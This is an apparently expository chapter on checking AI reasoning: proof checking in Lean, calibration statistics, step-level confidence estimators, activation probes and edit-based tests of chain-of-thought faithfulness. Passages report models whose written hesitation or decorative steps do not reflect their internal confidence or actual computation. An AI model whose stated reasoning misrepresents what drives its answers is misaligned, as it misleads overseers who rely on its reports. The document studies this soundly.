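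The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on. None of the three had Lean code. A reader can easily miss a wrong sign in a long argument, but Lean's kernel would have rejected the step that depended on it. The withdrawals don't give an error rate for the other papers without code, since one day is little time to read several hundred proofs.

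Lean code can also contain gaps. The writer can put "sorry" in place of an unfinished proof, and everything built on that step then rests on an assumption. Readers have to check that no "sorry" remains and that nobody has added a convenient axiom. Xena recommends running such checks on any AI-written code, and adds that nobody had yet done so systematically for the OpenAI release.

The kernel itself may have bugs. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner recounts that AI models became very good at finding such bugs that year, which led to a short spike of discoveries in Lean and other checkers. Users can protect themselves by running a proof through several independent checkers, in the hope that no two share a bug. Breitner also wrote a formally verified checker, which mathematicians used in November 2026 on the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He had not seen any AI agent exploit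 a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to. For most readers of a Lean proof, a mistranslated statement is a more realistic worry than a faulty kernel.

Even a complete Lean proof of the right theorem doesn't show that the model's chain of thought or the accompanying English paper is correct. The Lean code may prove the theorem by a different argument, and the paper may still have a wrong sign.

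### Why causal claims need more than a proof

A proof checker can verify that the conclusion of a causal argument follows from its premises, but not that the premises are true. In the cold store example, "the store warmed" follows from "the compressor stopped" and "if the compressor stops, the store warms", and Lean would accept the argument. Lean would also accept it with "thermostat" in place of "compressor", because that version is equally valid, so proof checking can't show which part broke.

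Logicians call an argument sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Arkoudas and Batzoglou point out that logic can settle whether the premises entail the conclusion, but we have to investigate the world to learn whether the premises are true. Their example is a regression, a formula fitted to past data and used to predict new cases. The prediction follows from the assumptions by pure deduction, so the uncertainty is in the assumptions, such as that the new cases resemble the old ones.

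The same division applies to the causal analyses in the previous section. In the study of voters who received mail, a checker could verify the algebra that turns two covariances into an effect, but not the assumption that the mail affected turnout in January only through the vote in November. If that assumption is false, the estimate is wrong. DoVerifier has the same limit, because it takes the causal graph as given. Questions generated from a stated graph are an exception, because their premises are true by definition.

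Some philosophers hold that all scientific reasoning is deduction with unstated premises, a view that Arkoudas and Batzoglou discuss without fully adopting. If that view is right, people could in principle rewrite any causal argument for a proof checker. This would be useful because they would have to state every assumption the argument depends on. For the cold store, they might have to state that the door stayed shut, that the thermostat's readings were accurate and that no other fault could have warmed the store by six o'clock. A technician could then check each assumption on site.

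## Comparing confidence scores with how often the model is right

One incident can't show whether a confidence score is calibrated, because the named cause is either right or wrong. Evaluators have to collect many scores, record which outputs were correct, and summarise the comparison in a statistic. Three statistics are common, and they can rank the same systems differently.

### Three statistics and three systems

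For n outputs, let pᵢ be the confidence score of output i, and let yᵢ be 1 if that output is correct and 0 if it isn't.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. A researcher sorts the outputs into bins by score, for example from 0.7 to 0.8, and compares each bin's average score with its share of correct outputs:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accₘ − confₘ|.

The sum runs over the bins. For bin m, nₘ is the number of outputs, accₘ is the share that are correct and confₘ is their average score. If 50 of 100 outputs have a score of 0.7 and 30 of those 50 are correct, their bin adds 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.7| = 0.05 to the ECE. A perfectly calibrated system has an ECE of 0.

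The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared gap between score and outcome:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

A lower Brier score is better. If the model's true chance of being right is q, the expected penalty for stating a confidence of p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q. This makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule, which is why some developers build training rewards from it.

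The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) measures discrimination. The curve plots the share of correct outputs that score above a threshold against the share of wrong outputs that do, for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(p_right > p_wrong) + ½ P(p_right = p_wrong).

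A score that carries no information gets 0.5, and one that ranks every correct output above every wrong one gets 1.

Three new hypothetical systems each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. System A gives every answer a score of 0.8. System B gives 0.95 when it is right and 0.65 when it is wrong. System C always gives 1.0.

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-task accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% |
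| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.16 | 0.0865 | 0.20 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

System B's confidence scores are off by 0.05 on each of the 80 correct answers and by 0.65 on each of the 20 wrong ones. Its ECE is therefore 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.17, and its Brier score is 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.65² = 0.0865.

Accuracy shows none of these differences. ECE ranks System A first, although its scores don't help identify the 20 wrong answers. A company using System B could catch all 20 errors by sending every answer that scored below 0.8 to an expert, but a reader who took 0.65 literally would expect about two thirds of those answers to be right, when all of them are wrong. AUROC is the same for A and C, even though C gives its 20 wrong answers full confidence. The Brier score orders the systems sensibly here, but it combines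 calibration and discrimination in one number. A system that gave right answers 1.0 and wrong answers 0.89 would have almost the same Brier score as System A, even though it would rank every right answer above every wrong one and have an ECE of 0.18.

Poor calibration is often easier to repair than poor discrimination. Someone who knows which of System B's past answers were right could replace its 0.95 scores with 1 and its 0.65 scores with 0. System A gives every answer 0.8, so replacing that score can't separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Rescaling scores without changing their order leaves AUROC unchanged but can change ECE substantially. In *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, Zhao (2026) used four formulas to convert the same token probabilities into confidence scores. All four ranked the solutions identically, but their ECE ranged from 0.133 to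 0.265.

ECE also depends on how the scores are binned. A single bin from 0.5 to 1 would hold all of System B's answers, with an average score of 0.89 and an accuracy of 0.80. The ECE would drop from 0.17 to 0.09, because scores that are too low for correct answers would partly cancel scores that are too high for wrong ones.

### Confidence in final answers

Current estimators do only moderately well on either property for reasoning models. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) compared more than ten kinds of estimator on 347,496 worked solutions from six open models with 4 to 33 billion parameters. The questions covered medicine, finance, law, mathematics and general reasoning. Most of the estimators were small programs that take a finished solution and return the probability that its final answer is right.

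The highest AUROC was 0.672, from estimators that use the text of the solution. The lowest ECE was 0.148, from estimators that model how the parts of the reasoning relate to one another. No method was best on both. With an AUROC of 0.672, a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one only about two-thirds of the time, so a clinic that reviewed only the low-scoring answers would miss many errors.

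A system could have both perfect AUROC and perfect calibration by giving 1 to every correct answer and 0 to every wrong one. But in preliminary runs, estimators tuned for AUROC alone were often very poorly calibrated. Khanmohammadi and colleagues therefore chose settings by 0.6 × AUROC + 0.4 × (1 − ECE). On that formula, System B would score 0.93, System A 0.70 and System C 0.62. The estimators also had to work across datasets, because the 10,000 training questions and the roughly 52,000 test questions came from different ones.

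*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025 to state their confidence in their answers to five sets of questions. The models often stated more than 85% confidence when they were wrong. They seemed well calibrated on two older, easier tests, where they got over 90% right, but poorly calibrated on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, where they got less than 40% right.

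Near-constant confidence produces this pattern. A model whose confidence is always 90% has an ECE of |0.9 − accuracy|, which is small on an easy test and large on a hard one. Across the five tests, the correlation between accuracy and ECE was −1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and −0.69 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best calibrated of the four models. A low ECE on an easy test is therefore poor evidence that a model's confidence is lower when its answers are wrong.

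Longer reasoning improved calibration where it improved accuracy. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, going from low to high reasoning effort raised average accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy barely rose and ECE increased. Mei and colleagues also looked at questions that the models got wrong at every level of effort. Accuracy on these questions is zero by construction, so ECE equals the average stated confidence. It increased with effort, more for o3-mini than for Claude.

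In a second pass of criticism, a fresh session received the question and the first session's reasoning and answer. It could not change the answer, only state its confidence in it. In one case, the first session dated an artwork commission to 1961 with 75% confidence, but the correct year was 1969. The second session wrote that the reasoning rested on guesses from the artists' biographies and lowered the confidence to 20%.

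A neutral request to think about the reasoning slightly raised the average expected calibration error (ECE) on the three harder tests, while a request to find flaws lowered it. The change in calibration also varied by model. It improved for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which became more confident on the second pass.

A lower ECE after criticism doesn't prove that the second pass found the errors. If System C lowered every score from 1.0 to 0.8, its ECE would fall from 0.20 to 0, but its scores still wouldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Mei and colleagues measured calibration but not discrimination, so part of the improvement for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 could have come from a uniform drop in scores.

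### What a step's score should predict

Unlike a confidence score for a final answer, a score for a step can be compared with the correctness of either the step or the final answer. In the vial problem, the model wrote that 6 × 12 = 74 but still reached the right answer. Suppose it gave that step a confidence of 0.9. Comparing the score with the correctness of the step adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 to the Brier sum, a large error, while comparing it with the correctness of the final answer adds only (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01.

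A study can compare a step's confidence score with whether the step is right or with whether the final answer is right. Someone who will act on the step needs the first comparison, but the second is more useful for deciding whether to stop a calculation early. Using the final answer also takes less work because nobody has to label steps. However, a score that predicts the final answer well may still fail to detect wrong steps.

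Mavi, Jaroria and Sun (2025), in *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks*, tested both targets on the same solutions. They had an 11-billion-parameter Llama model solve school arithmetic problems step by step with a calculator. In 60 of 879 cases, it reached the right answer after flawed steps. In one of these, the model assumed that two people were 5 and 15 years old, which the question never stated, but its answer was still right because only the sum of their ages mattered. GPT-5 labelled the steps, and a manual check of 100 samples found its labels more than 96% accurate, so a few of the 60 may be labelling mistakes.

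They then compared giving the whole solution one score with scoring each step given only what came before it and flagging the solution if any step looked bad. The table gives AUROC for four estimators, first against labels for the reasoning and then against labels for the final answer.

| Estimator | Reasoning: whole solution | Reasoning: step by step | Answer: whole solution | Answer: step by step |
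|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained to predict errors | 0.843 | 0.907 | 0.869 | 0.872 |
| GPT-4.1-mini as judge | 0.880 | 0.670 | 0.895 | 0.662 |
| Probe on activations | 0.608 | 0.750 | 0.605 | 0.738 |
| The solver's stated confidence | 0.556 | 0.546 | 0.560 | 0.559 |

For the trained model, scoring step by step added 0.064 when the target was correct reasoning but only 0.003 when the target was the final answer. A team that checked only against final answers would conclude that step scores barely help. It might even prefer the single score, whose ECE against final answers was 0.075, compared with 0.144 for the step scores. Part of that gap is expected, because a score that drops at a flawed step looks miscalibrated when the final answer is still correct.

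In 60 cases, the solution reached the right answer through flawed steps. The trained model flagged 60% of these when it scored each step, which was the best result of any method but still missed 24 cases. It flagged 37% when it scored the whole solution. GPT-4.1-mini flagged more when scoring whole solutions (50%) than when scoring steps (30%), so scoring step by step doesn't help every estimator. The solver's own stated confidence flagged none of the cases when given for each step and 5% when given for the whole solution.

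These AUROC values are much higher than those Khanmohammadi and colleagues reported, partly because Mavi and colleagues trained and tested their estimators on the same kind of problem. Step scores had a clearer advantage in their other test, which used conversations about a text. The conversations averaged 13.5 questions each, and only 16% were free of errors. The trained model's AUROC rose from 0.689 with one score per conversation to 0.952 with one per answer.

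### Does confidence get worse as reasoning goes on?

Zhao studied how confidence changes within a solution, using 300 school arithmetic problems and a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Each step's score was the average log-probability of its tokens, rescaled to between 0 and 1. Zhao had no labels for the steps, so ECE was calculated by comparing each step's score with the correctness of the final answer. It rose from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth. Because the comparison uses the final answer, Zhao calls it predictive calibration and warns against taking it as evidence about the steps themselves.

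The rise in ECE may come more from which problems reach the later steps than from the reasoning itself. At the first step, all 300 scores lay between 0.802 and 0.818, and Zhao reports that average confidence stayed nearly constant afterwards. With scores near 0.81, an ECE of 0.186 corresponds to an accuracy of about 63%, which was the model's accuracy on all 300 problems. An ECE of 0.312 corresponds to about 50%. Only 42 solutions reached the eighth step by one of Zhao's counts, and 25 by another. If long solutions mostly belong to hard problems, the model gets fewer of them right, and ECE rises even though no individual score has become less accurate.

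The overconfidence also depends on this sample. On the full set of 1,319 problems, the same model got about 90% right, so a constant score of 0.81 would have been too low.

Zhao found a more useful signal in how the model's likely answer changed along the way. After each step, the model finished the solution five times, and Zhao computed the entropy of the five answers,

H = −Σ P(a) log P(a),

where P(a) is the share of the five that gave answer a. Entropy is 0 if all five agree and 0.67 if they split three to two. Solutions in which entropy never rose from one step to the next were right 68.8% of the time, compared with 46.8% for the rest. The gap was 11.5 points on the full set and 33.3 points on a set of competition problems. The total fall in entropy predicted nothing, partly because some solutions quickly settled on a wrong answer.

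This signal predicts the final answer too, and it can't detect a mistake the model makes consistently. A model that calculated 6 × 12 as 74 and then always reached the same final answer would have low entropy throughout. In the sample of 300, 31% of the solutions with steadily falling entropy were wrong.

### Confidence from agreement with correct solutions

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution*, also start from final answers but use them to score individual steps. They sample 20 solutions to a problem and keep those with the right answer. A step then gets a high score if it resembles steps in these solutions:

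score of step t = average over correct solutions S of Agg{similarity(t, t′) for each step t′ in S}.

Agg takes either the closest match or the average similarity. For a question about the total price of pencils and notebooks, one correct solution may work out the price of the pencils first and another the price of the notebooks. Both contain the same two intermediate prices, so the steps in both score well. If a solution adds where it should multiply, that step scores low because the correct solutions don't contain it.

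A second version also accounts for how steps depend on one another. It represents each solution as a graph, finds the largest part it shares with correct solutions, and trains a network to predict which steps belong to that part. The trained network can score new solutions without access to the correct answer. Across three models and three datasets, this version had the best AUROC in seven of nine comparisons, with values from 0.58 to 0.81.

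The graph version's ECE ranged from 0.18 to 0.41, although Liu and colleagues describe their scores as well calibrated. On one multi-step reading test with Phi-4-reasoning, the graph version had an AUROC of 0.66 and an ECE of 0.36, while a simple measure of token entropy had an AUROC of 0.60 and an ECE of 0.05. The graph scores are better suited to choosing which steps to inspect first than to estimating how likely a step is to be right.

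They also showed models their earlier solutions with the step scores attached and asked them to try again. This corrected up to 13.5% more wrong answers than telling the model only that its answer was wrong. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the scores, because the models that received them also saw their earlier reasoning.

Agreement with correct solutions is least reliable as a confidence score when a reasoning shortcut lets the model reach the right answer through a wrong step. Suppose the compressor broke in a cold store, and the correct answer is "equipment failure". If most of the sampled solutions that reach this answer blame the thermostat, that step gets a high score, and the rare solution that names the compressor gets a low one.

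### Probes that read correctness from activations

Researchers can train a probe to predict correctness from a model's activations instead of relying on its unreliable statements of confidence. Mavi and colleagues trained a five-layer network to predict errors from the last internal state the solver computed before finishing a step. On individual steps, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.750 for the arithmetic problems and 0.919 for the conversations, compared with 0.546 and 0.624 for the same model's stated confidence. The activations therefore contained information about correctness that was missing from the model's stated confidence.

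On both tasks, a model trained to predict errors from the written text did better than the probe, scoring 0.907 and 0.952, so the probe's results don't show that the language model has private knowledge of its errors. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the error-predicting model was far larger than the probe. But Khanmohammadi and colleagues limited every estimator to 3.2 million trainable parameters, and the best AUROC still came from reading the text. Their more elaborate networks for reading activations didn't reliably beat simple ones, which they take as a sign that methods using only one internal state per passage of reasoning have a performance ceiling.

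Probes also differ in when they read the model's activations. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested a probe that uses only the activations after the question, before the model has written any reasoning. Any success it has must come from the question, such as how hard questions of that type usually are. Another probe they tested reads the activations after each passage of reasoning that ends in a provisional answer, and reports the first score above a threshold. Its scores could reflect errors in the reasoning or the same general difficulty, and AUROC doesn't distinguish between the two.

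### Confidence in intermediate concepts

Training on final answers does not penalize a network for being confident in a reasoning shortcut, such as reading pedestrians as red lights. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts*, measured this confidence on sums of handwritten digits from 0 to 4. They chose training pairs whose sums determined the value of the handwritten 0 but not the values of the other digits. DeepProbLog's expected calibration error was 0.02 for the sums and 0.69 for the digits, so checking its confidence only in the sums would have missed the poor calibration on the digits.

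Their method, BEARS, doesn't try to remove the shortcut. It trains several networks, usually 5 to 10, and averages what they report. Each new network maximises

log-likelihood of the labels + γ₁ × difference from the average + γ₂ × entropy.

The "difference" is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the network's concept probabilities are from those of the networks already in the group. The entropy term encourages the network to spread its own probabilities across concepts, and γ₁ and γ₂ set the weights of the two terms. Training therefore pushes the networks towards the same final answers but different concepts. In the driving example, one network may classify both pedestrians and red lights as red lights, and another may classify both as pedestrians. Averaging their outputs gives each concept a probability of 50%. Both networks still have to recognise green lights to get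 the labels right, so confidence in that concept stays high.

| System | ECE for sums | ECE for digits | ECE for digits in new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.02 → 0.09 | 0.69 → 0.37 | 0.87 → 0.38 |
| Semantic Loss | 0.01 → 0.01 | 0.71 → 0.38 | 0.88 → 0.37 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.02 → 0.06 | 0.70 → 0.36 | 0.87 → 0.32 |

BEARS roughly halved the calibration error (ECE) for digits without using any digit labels, but slightly worsened calibration for the sums in two of the three systems. It correctly became uncertain about every digit except 0. An ordinary group of networks, trained to differ without regard to the rules, reduced DeepProbLog's digit ECE only to 0.64. On real driving scenes, BEARS reduced the ECE for all concepts together from 0.84 to 0.58.

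Those errors are still large, and a user who learns that a concept is unreliable still doesn't know the right one. But the uncertainty can help people decide what to label. On a task with coloured shapes, Marconato and colleagues used it to choose objects for people to label. After 50 labels, more than 90% of the concepts were right, compared with about 75% when they chose objects at random or by the original system's uncertainty.

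In the cold store example, BEARS would train one cause module that predicts a compressor fault and another that predicts a thermostat fault. Averaging their predictions would show the technician that both parts need checking. The method requires fixed rules that map causes to answers. It was tested on image networks with such rules, which language models usually lack.

### Confidence in causal claims

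Calibration is hard to measure on causal questions because someone has to know the true cause before they can score the model's confidence. An easier task is to identify whether a sentence makes a causal claim, true or false. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci, 2025) used more than 18,000 sentences based on the conclusions of biomedical papers. Seven models with up to 12 billion parameters had to decide whether each sentence stated a direct cause, a hedged cause ("may increase"), a correlation or no relationship.

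| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 24.8% | 0.07 |
| Pythia-7B | 25.1% | 0.13 |
| Dolly-7B | 24.0% | 0.36 |
| Dolly-12B | 21.2% | 0.56 |
| Qwen-7B | 32.8% | 0.49 |

Pythia-1.4B had the best calibration even though it was guessing, so choosing a model by ECE alone would favor one that couldn't do the task. It spread its probability almost evenly over the four options, with an average entropy of 1.34 out of a maximum of 1.39, and was right about a quarter of the time. System A had the same profile but was much more accurate. Qwen-7B had the highest accuracy and assigned more than 95% probability to most of its answers.

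A program that always answered "no relationship" would be more accurate than every model tested, even Qwen, because about 42% of the original sentences state no relationship and the newer ones follow the same distribution. Comparing Qwen's accuracy with the 25% expected from guessing therefore makes it look more impressive than it is.

Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, makes models overconfident. Results for Dolly-7B, an instruction-tuned version of Pythia-7B, support this, since its accuracy is hardly different from Pythia's but its ECE is almost three times as high. Qwen is weaker evidence because its training data also differs from that of the other models.

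The models were least accurate on hedged causes, at 19% compared with 31% for direct causes. Their uncertainty, measured by entropy, was also highest on hedged causes, as it should be. Half of the original sentences came from texts that were in most of the models' training data, but the models did no better on those than on sentences published later. The study's results all come from small, older models, and recognising a causal claim in a sentence is a much simpler task than working out what spoiled the vaccine.

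The familiar half of the test came from The Pile, a public collection of texts on which six of the seven models had trained. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues caution that a model rarely memorises a sentence unless it appears many times in the collection, so the test shows that exposure didn't help but can't rule out that memorisation would.

### Agreement between stated and internal confidence

All the measures so far compare confidence with correctness. Another approach compares the confidence that a model's words convey with an estimate of its internal confidence. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, call this agreement "faithful calibration", so "faithful" here means neither step correctness nor step dependence. For each step they compute

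agreement = 1 − |D − C|,

where D is how decisive the wording sounds and C is the internal confidence, both from 0 to 1. A model judge rates D, so that "this must be" gets a high value and "perhaps" a low one. A step with D = 0.9 and C = 0.6 has an agreement of 0.7.

They estimate the confidence score, C, in three ways. The first combines token probabilities with the model's internal states and carries confidence over from earlier steps. The second uses only token probabilities. The third has the model continue ten times from the same point and sets C to the share of continuations consistent with the original step.

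A small version of DeepSeek-R1 illustrates how separate this is from being right. It answered 63% of questions correctly on a mathematics competition and 6% on a set of very hard expert questions. Its agreement, averaged over the range of its confidence, was almost the same on both:

| Estimate of internal confidence | Competition (63% correct) | Expert questions (6% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Internal states and token probabilities | 0.79 | 0.76 |
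| Token probabilities | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Repeated continuations | 0.66 | 0.65 |

A model's stated and internal confidence can therefore be equally high even when almost all its answers are wrong. System C's two scores would agree perfectly if its internal confidence were also 1.0.

Agreement scores between 0.65 and 0.79 are weak evidence that the wording follows the internal signal. Two unrelated numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 differ by a third on average, which gives an agreement of 0.67, and two spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 would get 0.83. The scale is also partly arbitrary, because Gani and colleagues divide the token-based measure by 8 and cap it at 1, and a different divisor would change the gap. Rank correlations are more informative. Across whole solutions, decisiveness had a correlation of 0.63 with the estimate from token probabilities but only 0.10 with the one from repeated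 continuations.

They also compared models before and after training on long worked solutions. On graduate-level science questions, a Llama model's decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while its internal confidence, by the first estimate, rose from 0.84 to 0.89. Agreement between the two fell from 0.82 to 0.53. The trained model hesitated and corrected itself more in writing without a matching drop in internal confidence, so a reader who takes "wait, let me check" as a sign of real doubt may be misled.

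### Why a score is high

None of these statistics shows what a score responds to. Zhao's comparison includes a score that ranks solutions only by length, from shortest to longest. It did as well as the entropy pattern on a summary of how many errors remain as a user accepts more answers (0.310 against 0.311, where lower is better). Short solutions probably tend to belong to easy problems, so length can predict correctness without anyone checking the reasoning.

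The same can happen with perfect calibration. Suppose the compressor causes 80% of the incidents at the cold store. A system that named the compressor every time, with 80% confidence, would have an ECE of 0 without reading any reports. A second system that studied the temperature log, was right 80% of the time, and stated 80% confidence each time would have the same calibration statistics. An investigator could tell them apart by editing the log so that it pointed to the door and checking whether the named cause and its score changed.

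## Changing the reasoning to see whether the answer and the confidence depend on it

To test whether the final answer depends on the cause the model named, the investigator changes only that cause, say from a broken thermostat to an open door. The temperature log, the report, the model and the instructions stay the same, so any change in the answer comes from the edit or from random variation in the model's output. Editing the log instead would test whether the named cause depends on the evidence.

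Past incidents wouldn't settle the question. The system may answer "human error" every time it names the door, but those reports probably mention an open door too, and the answer module could have taken its answer straight from the report. An edit removes this ambiguity because the investigator chooses the step independently of the report. In the notation for interventions from the section on reference answers, the effect of the step is

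P(answer | do(step = original)) − P(answer | do(step = edited)).

If the model gives "equipment failure" a probability of 0.95 with the thermostat in its reasoning and 0.15 with the door there instead, the effect of the edit is 0.80. The test is informative only if the edit should change the answer. Replacing the thermostat with the compressor should still lead to "equipment failure", so an unchanged answer would not show whether the answer depends on the reasoning. Investigators can test a confidence score in a similar way, by changing the reasoning and checking whether the score changes.

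### Deletion and corruption

In an early set of these tests, Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or put mistakes into them, then checked whether the final answer changed (*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, 2023). According to Kim and Kim (*Reasoning or Fluency?*, 2026), the results showed that reliance on the written chain varies substantially between models and between tasks.

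Deletion and corruption can give different results for the same model. A capable model can work out that the cold store fills 9 boxes of vials before writing anything, so deleting the chain changes nothing. The same model might still copy a wrong number inserted into the chain, because it uses the chain when there is one, even though it doesn't need it.

These tests mostly treated the chain as a whole, so a 50-step chain could pass even if only two steps mattered, and the test wouldn't show which two.

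### The effect of one step

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, estimate the effect of each step separately. Right after the step, they append the words "The final result is", which force the model to answer on the spot. They record the probability of y\*, the answer that the model gives after its full chain, whether or not y\* is correct. Then they add small random offsets to the numbers in the step and record the probability again. They make this comparison twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with all the earlier steps altered too:

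effect in intact context = P(y\* | earlier steps intact, step intact) − P(y\* | earlier steps intact, step altered)

effect in altered context = P(y\* | earlier steps altered, step intact) − P(y\* | earlier steps altered, step altered)

The step's score is the average of the two effects, ignoring their signs.

Two invented cases show why one comparison isn't enough. In the vial problem, suppose the model calculates that 72 − 9 = 63 vials are left, then checks this result in another step. In a shopping problem, suppose it adds the price of the pencils to the price of the notebooks, and the step under test gives the notebooks' price.

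| Step under test | Earlier steps | P(y\*), step intact | P(y\*), step altered | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check of the vials | Intact | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| Check of the vials | Altered | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Price of the notebooks | Intact | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Price of the notebooks | Altered | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

When the earlier steps are right, altering the check hardly affects the answer because the correct number is still there. When the earlier steps are wrong, an intact check can correct the answer. Altering the notebooks' price changes the total, but the right notebooks' price can't correct the total if the pencils' price is wrong. Either comparison alone would therefore make one of these steps look unimportant. The combined scores are 0.31 for the check and 0.46 for the notebooks' price.

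Most real steps scored far lower. For a 7-billion-parameter model on AIME problems, the mean score was about 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. Zhao and colleagues call steps that score 0.005 or less "decorative", since altering them shifts the probability of the answer by half a percentage point or less on average. On the MATH dataset of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps of Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of these steps were intermediate calculations, but in some the model appeared to check its own work. Steps with high and low scores alternated within the same chain, so someone who read only part of it could easily miss the steps that most affected the answer.

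To test the scores, Zhao and colleagues deleted steps from the reasoning chains of Nemotron3-Super-120B and had it answer again. Deleting the lower-scoring half preserved most of its accuracy, while deleting the highest-scoring steps lowered accuracy quickly. They also trained a smaller model, Nemotron3-Nano-30B, on 300 shortened chains. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88% while its average chain fell by a third, from 732 tokens to 488, although the paper's text gives the reduction as 66%.

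They found a matching signal in the activations. They computed a direction by subtracting the average activation of low-scoring steps from that of high-scoring steps, then added it to altered steps that had not changed the 7-billion-parameter model's answers. At the most responsive layer, this turned 55% of the model's right answers on one competition set into wrong ones, compared with 4% for a random direction of the same size. Subtracting the direction from altered steps that had led the model to wrong answers restored 56% of the right answers, compared with 27% for the random direction. The second result is weaker evidence, because almost any disturbance can reduce a wrong step's effect on the answer. For a Nemotron model on AIME, the random direction alone restored 77%.

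### What the size of an effect can hide

A step can have a small effect because the model can get the same information elsewhere. The altered context removes one such source, the earlier steps, but leaves the question intact, so a model can still calculate 6 × 12 from the question without writing it down. Deleting many steps together partly addresses this problem. If the steps scored low only because they duplicated one another's information, deleting half the chain should have had a larger effect. But the model could also have redone the missing work internally.

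The edit can introduce a noticeable error. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, the model checks a trigonometric simplification, and the random offsets turn cos² x into cos⁴ x and a 1 into a 4. A model that detects the error and disregards it gets the same low score as a model that never used the step, and because it has to answer immediately, it cannot point out the error. Some "decorative" steps may therefore be steps that the model had checked.

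A false step can also have a large effect on the answer. If a model writes 6 × 12 = 74 and then subtracts 9 to get 65, its answer depends heavily on the false step. Zhao and colleagues deliberately ignore the sign of the effect in their score, because they want to measure how much the model uses a step, whether the step helps or harms. Whether the step is correct therefore needs a separate check.

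### Edits with one right consequence

When someone alters a number in free text, it isn't always clear what the new answer should be. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, avoid this by using tasks in which a fixed rule turns the intermediate output into the answer. They tested twelve open models from four families, with up to 235 billion parameters, on four tasks:

- grading chemistry answers with a checklist, where the grade is the number of items marked true;
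- fact-checking a claim with a list of yes-or-no questions;
- checking a statement against a table by writing a query;
- predicting the output of a short program by listing its variables line by line.

In one case, Qwen-3 8B grades a student's explanation of why silicon's fifth electron is so much harder to remove than its fourth. The model marks seven checklist items true and gives a grade of 7. The researchers change one item to false, put the edited checklist at the start of the model's reply, and have it continue from there. The model then gives a grade of 6, which is the only grade that follows from the edited checklist.

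When the model's checklist is wrong, the researchers replace it with the correct one. For another student, the same model marked four items true but gave a grade of 6, which already breaks the rule. With the correct checklist, which has two true items, it gave a grade of 2.

For every case, they recorded whether the model's first answer followed from its original structure, whether its new answer followed from the edited structure, and whether both did. The table shows averages across the twelve models.

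| Task | Follows the original | Follows the edited version | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grading | 63% | 58% | 46% |
| Fact-checking | 70% | 55% | 46% |
| Table checking | 29% | 48% | 22% |
| Program tracing | 46% | 30% | 23% |

Somov and colleagues conclude that models don't reliably update their answers, based on each model's gap between the first and last columns. This gap exaggerates the failure to update because the last column requires two successes and the first only one. Comparing the first two columns is fairer. In chemistry grading, an edit lowered consistency by only 5 points on average and didn't change it for the largest model (83% before and after). In table checking, consistency rose after an edit.

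The strongest evidence comes from program tracing. One program adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. For an input of 3, the trace lists y = 4 and the output is 8. If the trace is changed to y = 7, the output should be 14. The largest Qwen model followed its own traces 74% of the time and edited traces 17% of the time, while Llama-3.1 70B fell from 60% to 47%. The Qwen model can evidently run the program from its source code without needing the trace. Before the edit, its outputs usually matched its traces because it had calculated both correctly and separately, which can't be detected by checking only whether the steps are correct.

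The models followed edits that broke a correct structure more often than edits that repaired a wrong one. That would be a problem for the cold store, where a technician would edit the cause to correct it. But the researchers could only test repairs on cases where the model had made a mistake. Those cases were probably harder, which may explain the difference.

They also had the model pass its checklist, query or trace to a small program, which applied the rule and gave the final answer. Across eight models, the gap mostly fell below 3 percentage points. The exact size of the improvement is uncertain, because the starting gap for Qwen-3 8B on fact-checking is 63 points in this comparison and 41 in the main results. The program also makes the answer depend on the structure by design, much as the image networks' simplest counting module could only add up the boxes it received. The model only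 has to copy the edited structure correctly, which is far easier than applying the rule itself.

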